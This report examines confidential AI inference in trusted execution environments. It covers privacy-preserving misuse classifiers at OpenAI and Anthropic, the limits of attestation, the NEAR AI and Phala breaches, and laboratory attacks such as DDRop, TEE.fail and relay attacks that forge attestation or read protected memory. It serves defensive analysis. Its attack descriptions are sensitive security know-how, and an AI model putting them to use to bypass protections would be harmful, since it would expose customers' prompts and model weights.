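A provider that cannot read prompts can still check them by running a classifier inside the TEE. The classifier reads the prompt and the answer, and only a short warning leaves. Attestation lets the customer confirm that nothing else leaves and the provider confirm that the check is running. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, considers TEEs for this kind of monitoring. MIRI notes that a purely mathematical proof of which model produced an answer would slow inference by several orders of magnitude.

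A classifier that retains nothing from earlier requests would miss misuse spread over many sessions. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing therefore uses a record stored on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the record, encrypted with the customer's keys.

OpenAI can act on a warning without seeing the text. The customer investigates with its own records, which it can choose to share if it appeals. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia of the consultancy Greyhound Research described how OpenAI differed from Anthropic in August: Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the investigation to the customer. Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's position in September. 凤凰网 reports that under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, warnings go straight to the customer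 without review by Anthropic's staff, and that the feature is free.

How well this works depends on who is misusing the model. If a bank employee asks for help with fraud, the bank has good reason to investigate the warning. But a company that opened hundreds of accounts to distill the model holds the evidence and will not share it. The provider can still close the accounts, but without the text it can't easily tell real misuse from a false alarm, so honest customers have to prove they did nothing wrong. For example, a bank's security team that studies malicious code could easily trigger a false alarm, and it would have to show OpenAI some of its most sensitive work to prove that its use was legitimate.

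Even if OpenAI's staff cannot read a stored record, its systems can, because the automated checks have to decrypt the record to analyse it. The customer can verify where the text goes if the checks run in an attested TEE, but depends on OpenAI's internal controls if they run on ordinary servers, as with any other ZDR promise. OpenAI's August announcement mentions customer-held keys but no protected hardware, so a customer would need to ask OpenAI where the checks run before signing.

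Updates also cause problems, because providers often change their classifiers as attackers adapt, and every change alters the measurements that customers are supposed to check. Publishing a classifier so that customers can inspect it would also let attackers test attacks against it. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that this kind of technology can improve both safety and privacy, but lists updates, appeals and incident handling among the open problems.

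### Who checks the attestations

Attestation is useful only if someone checks it, and a busy company may not. Cohere's proxy and Apple's phones largely solve this by checking automatically every time. However, they only compare a fingerprint of the code with an approved list, so someone still has to read the code itself, and few people do.

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) surveys smaller providers that sell TEE-based inference, such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice. In 2025, the security firm zkSecurity audited dstack, a component that all three services rely on. Volunteers do most of the checking, and Miller knows of no other professional audit of this software and no bug bounty (a reward for reporting flaws) that covers it.

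The volunteer reviewers are good but miss some flaws. Venice passes encrypted prompts on to other providers' protected machines. In November, a researcher known as KTibow reported that the key used to encrypt the answer was sent outside the encryption, so Venice, or anyone who had broken into its servers, could replace the key and read the answer. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller, had missed the flaw. Attestation could not detect it because the protected machine was running the correct software.

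Not every customer has to be an expert, because if all customers receive the same published software, one competent reader who finds a problem protects them all. This is why Apple's public log and Cohere's signed releases matter more than any single customer's diligence. The approach works less well for a small provider with few customers, where perhaps nobody reads the software.

A bank with an encrypted vault could pay an outside auditor to rebuild each new release and compare the fingerprints, and have its own staff watch the log for unexpected releases. The proxy deserves the same attention because it is Cohere's software, runs inside the bank's network and handles every prompt before encryption. Cohere advises customers to pin the version they use in production so that it updates only when they choose. The bank can also block the proxy from connecting to anything except the vault and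 the services it needs for its checks.

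## Breaches at two providers that used trusted execution environments

NEAR AI and Phala both sell inference that runs inside TEEs, and both reported intrusions in November 2026. NEAR AI's intruder exploited a flaw in software running inside the protected machine, and Phala had left a server in a mode that bypassed the protection. As far as anyone has reported, neither intruder broke the hardware.

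### The intruder in NEAR AI's protected server

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), which the company published on November 9, traces the intrusion to SGLang, the open-source serving framework on its machines. A flaw in SGLang let the intruder run code on one inference server and move from there into other parts of the company's infrastructure. NEAR AI has confirmed some of the losses, while others are only possible:

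| Data | What NEAR AI reports |
|---|---|
| Names and email addresses of about 100 users, with plan and balance details for some | The intruder downloaded them |
| Chat history, settings and logs of 18 AI agents | The intruder retrieved them |
| API keys of two customers | Exposed in logs, since revoked |
| Requests on the server on November 8, including confidential ones | The intruder could have observed them |
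| Stored conversations and uploaded files in Private Chat, a discontinued product | No sign of access |

NEAR AI's main selling point is confidential inference, but the 18 agents ran on an older system outside its TEE, so their owners had only ordinary protection. A bank that buys from such a provider should ask which products run in the TEE.

The possible exposure of confidential requests is more troubling, because confidential mode is supposed to hide them even from NEAR AI's staff. SGLang needs readable input to run the model, so an intruder running code on the same server could also read it. Only requests in progress at the time were at risk, but the report does not give their number.

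The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) identified other information that NEAR AI had not disclosed. NEAR AI had not said which versions of SGLang had the flaw or whether the project had released a fix, so other companies running SGLang could not tell whether they were vulnerable. It told users who had not heard from it that they didn't need to do anything, but did not say whether it had contacted the people whose requests passed through the server on November 8. The Brave browser runs some of its Leo assistant chats in NEAR AI's TEE, and NEAR AI has not said whether the affected server handled any of them.

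Miller attributes the breach partly to NEAR AI's mistakes, which the company left out of its report. SGLang has administrative functions that are meant to be password-protected, and one of them can run code contained in the data it receives. NEAR AI never set the password. Its proxy, which receives requests from outside, should still have blocked outside access to these functions, but a bug let a request through.

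Both accounts can be true, but the remedies differ. If the fault is mainly in SGLang, other operators have to wait for the project to fix it. If Miller is right, an operator that sets a password and checks its proxy is probably much safer already.

Miller also dates the attack to November 6–8, whereas NEAR AI says the intruder could have observed requests on November 8. The intruder may have spent the earlier days getting in. If not, requests were exposed for longer than NEAR AI's report suggests.

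NEAR AI has since fixed SGLang on all its inference servers, revoked administrators' credentials, replaced the agents' access tokens and taken Private Chat offline. It says it now analyses the inference software and the services around the TEE as strictly as the TEE itself.

### Why attestation did not help

Attestation would not have warned NEAR AI's customers. NEAR AI had chosen to run the vulnerable SGLang, so the software's measurements would have matched the published code, and the intruder added code only after start-up.

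SGLang was part of the trusted computing base, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in it. SC Media's *Significant security flaws flagged in LangSmith, SGLang* reported flaws that could let attackers run code on SGLang servers. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws at Carnegie Mellon University, has since listed several more, including another that allows attackers to run code and one that reveals access keys. NEAR AI has not said whether its flaw was already known.

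One flaw on CERT/CC's list lets outsiders copy model weights from a server whose operator has set no access keys. Even if the model's owner checks the attestation and releases the decryption key only to the approved machine, a bug in the approved software can still expose the weights.

GIFT-CC, the research design that keeps the serving framework outside the TEE, should protect prompts against a flaw like NEAR AI's, because an intruder who took over the framework would find only encrypted tokens.

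The intruder also used the protected server to reach other NEAR AI systems. A TEE does not limit what the software inside it can connect to, so a provider has to restrict those connections separately.

### Phala's server in bypass mode

Phala promised its customers more evidence than most providers do. According to Phala's *Private Inference*, no intermediary on the host machine handles unencrypted text. Each answer also comes with the identifier of a signed receipt, which the customer can check against a fresh attestation of Phala's gateway.

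Miller, citing Phala's incident report, writes that the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, which lets developers test software without all of its security checks. The attack also depended on a break-in at Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Miller thinks a properly used TEE should have stopped the theft.

Phala had received a similar warning earlier from Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, who reported that some of its production traffic passed through software left in development bypass mode.

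Miller links the breach to the Dragos study, which found three breached providers but did not name them. OpenRouter has not named the three providers it removed either. Based on a post on X, Miller writes that they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala.

OpenRouter had sent Phala most of Phala's traffic, between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day in the month before November 11. It sent none after that date, which was eight days before Dragos published its findings.

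Miller considers TEE providers overrepresented among the three because they carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's tokens. If the three had been drawn at random in proportion to traffic, the chance of including at least one TEE provider would be about 1 − 0.995³, or 1.5%. But Dragos tested providers, and a small one could fail the test as easily as a large one. Attackers also do not choose victims by token count. One case is too few to show whether TEE providers suffer more breaches than others, but it shows that customers cannot treat the TEE label as proof of protection.

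Customers need evidence that the machine that will handle their own request has its protections turned on. Cohere's proxy is designed to enforce this by sending nothing to a vault where debugging is enabled. Phala advises auditors to check that its service "fails closed", meaning that it refuses a request when it cannot verify the protected machine behind it. Its documentation applies this to requests that require verification, which suggests that other requests may go through without it.

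A bank that reached Phala through OpenRouter would normally have depended on the gateway to check Phala's evidence.

### An earlier breach at Phala

Phala's cloud service also lets customers run their own programs in confidential virtual machines. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) reports that an attacker altered about 100 of these machines between May 31 and June 1, 2026. Some of the service's functions changed a machine without checking that the person asking owned it. The attacker used them to replace a script that runs inside the machine at start-up, after the machine has decrypted its secrets. The new script sent those secrets to the attacker.

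Phala reports that the attack did not affect the TEE hardware or the chain of signatures behind attestation. Customers' secrets leaked because a management system outside the TEE could control what ran inside it. Machines that used Phala's "onchain" key management were safe because changes to them went through a path that the bug did not affect.

A key service like EnclaveX's releases keys only to approved software, so it should have withheld the secrets from an altered machine if its policy covered the start-up script.

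Phala traces the missing check partly to an AI coding assistant, which helped write the code and used a simpler machine lookup that ignored ownership. The code worked for legitimate owners, so Phala's tests passed, and its human review also missed the problem.

About 16 hours after the first unauthorised change, a customer noticed something odd. Phala then fixed the bug within an hour, reversed the changes, and told affected customers to rebuild their machines and replace every secret on them. The company had kept a full log of the attacker's actions but was not watching it in real time. It now tests automatically for missing ownership checks and plans, in the longer term, to limit where protected machines can send data.

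### Warnings that reviewers published

Teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, had noticed part of the weakness months earlier. It has published a review of every software image NEAR AI has released since July, dozens in all. According to Miller, teemoon noted in August that SGLang's administrative functions needed no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy stood between them and outside requests.

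The reviewers did not find the function that could run code or the bug in the proxy. On its page about the incident, teemoon acknowledges that its audits "recorded the open door and missed both" of the steps the intruder used. NEAR AI could still have acted on the warning without knowing either step, because a password would probably have blocked the attack.

NEAR AI publishes its code and settings so that outsiders can check them. This let teemoon find the missing password, but an attacker could have read the same files. Publishing them improves security only if the provider acts on what reviewers report, and the password was still missing in November.

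The flaw that KTibow reported in Venice's encryption shows a different limit of outside review. NEAR AI designed the format that Venice uses, and Phala keeps it as an older option. The key for the answer travels outside the encryption, and Venice's server replaces it on every request, so a customer would have trouble telling a malicious replacement from a routine one. Sending the key inside the encrypted part of the request would prevent Venice from replacing it unnoticed. KTibow also warned that Venice or Phala could recover the whole conversation, but did not report a theft.

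Four volunteer reviews missed this flaw. If each had an independent 50% chance of catching it, all four would miss it only one time in 16. Either the flaw was hard to see or the reviewers shared a blind spot. The reviews were not fully independent, because Juraj Bednar, a Slovak developer who had built a tool for encrypting requests to Venice, wrote two of them.

### What a professional audit takes

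Meta paid for much deeper reviews of the TEE service that processes WhatsApp messages. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, spent 115 person-days on its review, or about 23 working weeks for one person. Trail of Bits, another security firm, lists 12 weeks of effort in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025). The two reports contain 49 findings in total, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

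Trail of Bits' audit of WhatsApp's Private Inference found 28 flaws and rated eight as high severity. One of the eight was that the service's attestation did not guarantee fresh evidence. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that several of the flaws compromised WhatsApp's privacy model and that Meta has patched them all. The audit took place before launch, so Meta could fix the flaws before customers relied on the service.

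Trail of Bits concludes that every input the measurements leave out, and every missing check, can become a vulnerability. Miller's method for reviewing smaller services starts from a similar idea. A reviewer obtains the attestation evidence and looks for anything the host could change without the change appearing in the evidence, either in the software that runs or in what that software can reach. This method suits errors in how a provider sets up a TEE, but a reviewer also has to look for ordinary bugs in approved software, such as the one in NEAR AI's proxy.

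The smaller providers have had far less professional scrutiny. Miller knows of only one professional audit, which covered dstack. SGLang and NEAR AI's proxy are separate programs, so the auditors had no reason to examine them.

An audit like Meta's would also go out of date quickly at a company that has released dozens of software images since July. A provider could pay for a thorough audit of the parts that rarely change and have someone review every update, as teemoon does. A customer such as a bank could also have read teemoon's August review, asked NEAR AI why its administrative functions had no password, and waited for an answer before sending client files.

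## Laboratory attacks on the hardware guarantee

Researchers have broken the hardware protection in the laboratory several times since 2025, whereas the intruders at NEAR AI and Phala got around it. DDRop, an attack that became public in September 2026, works against Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Scalable SGX, the server version of SGX.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who controls the server's hypervisor and start-up software, whom confidential computing is supposed to shut out. The attacker must also visit the machine once to fit an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. Fitting it takes minutes, and the rest of the attack runs in software. The attack does not require a bug in the protected virtual machine.

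The parts cost $159 per device if someone builds ten, not counting research and assembly. The team has released its designs, so a second attacker could skip most of the research.

### Why encrypted memory can be out of date

All three technologies encrypt what the processor writes to main memory, so someone who taps the connection between processor and memory sees scrambled data. But when the processor reads the data back, it cannot verify that the data is the latest version, a guarantee researchers call freshness.

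Suppose a protected program stores a single value, whether a certain bank employee may open client files. In the morning the value is "yes", and the processor stores it in encrypted form as K7Q2. At noon the employee leaves the bank, and the program changes the value to "no", which encrypts to M4XP. An attacker makes the noon change disappear on its way to memory:

| Time | What the program does | Memory without the attack | Memory with the attack |
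|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | Writes "yes" | K7Q2 | K7Q2 |
| Noon | Writes "no" | M4XP | K7Q2 |
| Afternoon | Reads the value | Gets "no" | Gets "yes" |

In the afternoon, the processor decrypts K7Q2 with the correct key and gets a valid answer that is several hours old. Making a system accept old data as new is called a replay, and the attacker did it without learning the key.

A counter would prevent this. Server processors encrypt memory roughly like this:

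stored text = encrypt(key, address, value)

If the processor also counted the writes to each address, and used the count both to encrypt the data and to check it on reading, K7Q2 would be tied to write number 1. The processor would check for write number 2 and reject K7Q2.

Counters are difficult to use in large memories because so many are needed. Processors handle memory in blocks of 64 bytes, and a terabyte holds about 16 billion blocks. With an eight-byte counter for each block, the counters would take up 125 gigabytes, far more than a processor can hold. They would have to sit in ordinary memory, where an attacker could replay them too, so they would need their own protection, and checking it would add memory traffic. Real designs can pack counters more tightly, but the overhead has kept them out of large servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as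 a step back. SGX on personal computers had stronger encryption but covered only 512 megabytes, and Intel weakened the encryption to cover up to a terabyte.

Without a counter, the same value at the same address also encrypts to the same text every time. Someone who only watches the memory traffic could learn that the encrypted text K7Q2 means "yes" and recognise it from then on. Two of the 2025 attacks worked this way.

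### What DDRop did to Intel TDX

In the DDRop attack, the attacker runs a virtual machine on the same server as the victim's. By discarding certain writes, the attacker gives this machine access to any address in the server's memory, including the records in which TDX keeps the status of every protected virtual machine. This step worked every time.

They then switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which is normally off in production because it lets the host read the machine's memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. The host copied the victim's memory as plain text, and the researchers put the original record back. The victim kept running, and its attestation still looked normal. On a server like the one that serves the bank, that memory would contain the client's file, and the weights if they were still there after loading.

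The researchers also forged attestation. They started a virtual machine with software of their choice and replaced its launch measurement, the record of what it had loaded, with a trusted machine's. Intel's firmware then issued a valid report containing the false measurement. A key service that relied on this report could send a model's decryption key to a machine whose owner could read everything on it.

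TDX uses logical integrity by default. Its optional mode, cryptographic integrity, stores a check value with the data so that the processor can detect tampering from another virtual machine. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the attack read a victim's memory and switched on its debug mode only under the default. The forged measurement worked under both modes, because the attacker tampered only with their own virtual machine. A provider that turns on the optional mode therefore protects the machines it is running, but its customers can still receive a forged report from somewhere else.

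The evidence is weaker for AMD. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that DDRop can interfere with a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP, but they forged attestation only on TDX.

### The attacks of 2025

DDRop followed three attacks in which researchers also placed a device on the memory connection. Two worked on DDR4, an older generation of server memory, and the third on DDR5, which current servers use.

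| Attack | Memory | What it broke | Cost of the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | SGX and SEV-SNP | About $50 |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | SGX attestation | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | TDX, Scalable SGX and SEV-SNP | $159 in parts |

Battering RAM is an attack developed at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. The Hacker News (2025) reports that its device behaves normally while the server starts and passes every check, then redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls. On SGX, this let the researchers freely read and change protected memory. Some of them had published an earlier attack, BadRAM, in 2024, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. KU Leuven presented Battering RAM as evidence that the underlying hardware was still exposed, and the researchers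 confirmed to SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update could fix the problem.

WireTap is a passive eavesdropping attack developed by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes equipment made from second-hand electronics. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the team extracted a server's attestation key within 45 minutes.

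Both attacks were specific to Intel's third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory, so a provider with newer servers could dismiss them until October 28, 2025, when the Georgia Tech and Purdue group published TEE.fail. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the new attack extended WireTap to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 and think hobbyists could do the same.

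Researchers took an attestation key from an Intel machine whose status was fully up to date, so requiring the latest updates would not have protected a customer. With the key, they could sign a report for any computer, including one with no protection. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from encryption software inside a confidential virtual machine. These processors have a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but a device on the memory connection can still read the encrypted data.

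Chuang and colleagues also attacked services in active use. Secret, a blockchain network that uses SGX to keep its data private, shares one master key among all the machines that run it. The researchers took a private key from one machine and could use it to obtain the master key. Designers of key services for model weights could avoid this weakness by not giving every server a secret that decrypts all the weights.

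### What TEE.fail meant for GPU attestation

TEE.fail undermined the pair of reports, one from the processor and one from the GPU, that a model owner checks, but it did not break NVIDIA's chips. Chuang and colleagues forged an Intel report and presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. This let them run GPU workloads with no TEE while passing NVIDIA's attestation.

Both applications attacked this way used dstack, Phala software that several small inference providers build on. One was a front end for an LLM. Customers of such a service would have seen correct evidence for both the processor and the GPU while the operator could read their prompts.

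An attacker needs physical access to a running server to read its memory, but can forge an attestation report with a key from just one genuine processor, which could be in a machine they bought themselves. If a bank's software accepts evidence from any genuine Intel processor, the bank depends on the physical security of all of them.

### The replies from Intel and AMD

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that it had never promised protection against them. Intel (2025) cites its own 2021 paper and states that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and "no integrity or anti-replay protection" against attackers with physical capabilities. It did not plan to list the attacks in CVE, the public catalogue of flaws. When TEE.fail appeared, Intel repeated that such attacks were out of scope. Intel (2025) also discloses that the security company Fortanix had separately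 reported a possible attack using a device that can replay memory. Intel had therefore acknowledged the lack of replay protection almost a year before DDRop.

AMD took the same position. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), which thanks the Battering RAM researchers among others, announces no fixes because the attack lies outside the published threat model, the list of attackers a product is meant to resist. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fixes for TEE.fail for the same reason. DDRop also needs a device on the memory connection, so it too falls outside both companies' stated threat models.

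The companies had set this limit before the attacks, which is a fair defence against the charge that they misled engineers who read the technical papers. The gap would also be hard to close. Chuang and colleagues write that they expect attacks of this kind to stay possible for the foreseeable future, because Intel told them it could not change the encryption on existing processors through an update.

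Intel suggested cryptographic integrity as an extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but lists the feature for fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. Battering RAM worked on third-generation Xeon processors, so a provider with the affected servers would have to replace them to use the feature. DDRop has since forged attestation with cryptographic integrity enabled.

A company can sometimes fix a flaw that falls outside its published threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack on its security processor that needs physical access and falls outside the same threat model. Because the fault was in firmware, AMD was able to release fixes for several processor families in December 2025 as an additional layer of defence.

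### Attacks that need no visit

Some attacks run entirely in software, without physical access, and the vendors' reply does not cover them. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, an attack that gives a malicious cloud host full access to the memory of virtual machines under SEV-SNP and lets it forge their attestation. It succeeded every time in the researchers' tests and needed no code inside the victim's machine. It exploited a flaw in how AMD's processors set up memory routing at start-up. The same group attacked this routing again in September 2026. XCA's *Mior* (2026) reports that a malicious hypervisor could once more read and change protected memory or forge attestation reports.

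AMD takes responsibility for fixing such faults. Its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists server processor updates from November and December 2025 for what appears to be the kind of flaw Fabricked used. Each update raises a version number in the attestation report, so a bank's software can refuse any server without the update. But no update removes the weakness DDRop exploits, and a report from an attacked machine looks the same as any other.

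Customers can expect more of these findings. *SKYFALL* shows that privileged software on AMD processors can recover a protected virtual machine's data from traces left in the processor's cache, and AMD has given the flaw a CVE number. In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel responds to researchers who inferred sensitive data from protected virtual machines by observing shared parts of the processor. Intel says programs inside the TEE can prevent this by following its guidance, which leaves part of the defense of an LLM service to the people who write its serving software.

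### Who can get near the server

Whether physical attacks belong outside the threat model depends on who has access to the machine and whom the customer wants to exclude. Chuang and colleagues point out that the chip makers assume a data centre whose operator provides physical security, while many services use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator.

The reply is reasonable for most attackers in a large rented cloud. A remote intruder with stolen administrator credentials cannot fit an interposer. The intruder who reached Fireworks' development machines through its cloud provider seems to have been this kind of attacker. A dishonest technician could fit one but would also need control of the server's software, and someone would have to place the bank's virtual machine on the modified server. An attacker must visit each server in person, so stealing data in bulk this way is slower than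 copying a stored dataset.

The reply fails if the attacker is the cloud company itself, which controls the building, the software and where each virtual machine runs. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list tampering during delivery and government-compelled physical access. A bank has reason to worry about compelled access if it chose confidential computing to keep a foreign government from ordering its cloud operator to hand over prompts. A TEE makes such an order harder to carry out, but the bank must still trust the operator.

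The risk is greater at a small hosting firm, where the person who administers the servers may also hold the key to the rack, so one employee could meet every requirement of the attack. The firm also has fewer people who might notice an attack and less reputation to lose. Customers who don't know the firm often buy because of the TEE, so the chip makers' exclusion removes the guarantee where they rely on it most. Some small providers rent their machines from a large cloud, so their own staff can't reach the hardware. The bank should ask for evidence of such an arrangement.

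Evidence of who controls a machine and where it is located is becoming available. Intel suggests that server owners identify the certificates they hold to show which machines they control. Chuang and colleagues report that services built on TEEs began to adopt checks on a machine's location after TEE.fail, and some are adding a stricter check, a list of individual processors that customers know to be in secure places. A key stolen from a processor not on the list would then be useless. This mainly restores reliance on the data centre's operator, and it would not stop an operator who attacks a listed machine.

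The reply is of little use to a model owner whose model runs on a customer's own premises. The customer has the server and may be able to take over the host's software. A location check would only confirm that the server is at the customer's site, where the customer could attack it. Most banks would not risk losing a contract and being sued to copy a model, but a model owner that sells to customers in many countries still has to consider the few that might, including any that a government could pressure.

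The GPU gives the weights a little more protection, because an interposer made for removable memory modules does not fit inside its sealed package. The weights are more exposed while they pass through main memory at start-up, even though that memory is encrypted. An owner could also require seals, cameras and inspections. These make tampering easier to detect, but an attacker may have copied the weights before an inspector finds a broken seal.

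### A genuine report and the wrong machine

Many services combine attestation with TLS in a protocol called attested TLS, which is supposed to give the customer an encrypted connection to a genuine TEE running approved software. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that the protocol does not guarantee this. An attacker can redirect a connection meant for a legitimate server to a compromised machine without the client noticing, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

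Suppose the bank wants to reach server A, which runs the approved software in a TEE, and an attacker controls server B. The bank checks A's evidence and correctly finds nothing wrong, but its encrypted session ends at B, where the attacker can read the client's file. Researchers call this a relay attack because the attacker passes on another server's evidence. TEE.fail used a similar trick, borrowing a genuine GPU report that described a different machine.

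The usual remedy is to bind the evidence to the connection, but Sardar and colleagues tested seven ways of doing this and none prevented the relay. SC Media attributes the flaw to the protocol, which checks whether a server's software is intact but not where the server is.

A list of approved processors would not stop a relay attack on its own. It blocks a forged report because the stolen key belongs to a processor that is not on the list, but in a relay the evidence comes from a legitimate server, which the list would accept.

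The problem, CVE-2026-33697, is rated high severity and affects Contrast, from the German company Edgeless Systems, and Private Processing, Meta's TEE service for WhatsApp. NCC Group and Trail of Bits had already spent months of working time examining Meta's service. Auditors mostly check whether a product implements its design correctly, so they can miss an error in a protocol that many products share, even if they audit each product carefully.

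The SEAT working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the TLS standards, works on attested connections. It is building formal verification into its standards, which means describing a protocol mathematically and having software search for any sequence of messages that would let an attacker break it. This could catch a relay attack before companies adopt the protocol. But such a proof has to assume that the hardware signs only true reports, and TEE.fail and DDRop both produced valid signatures on false ones.

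Dependence on the chip makers also worries regulators in Europe, where companies promote confidential computing as a foundation for "sovereign" clouds, outside the control of foreign governments. Researchers and Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, have questioned whether it can deliver that. A European bank would still rely on keys from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, all American companies.
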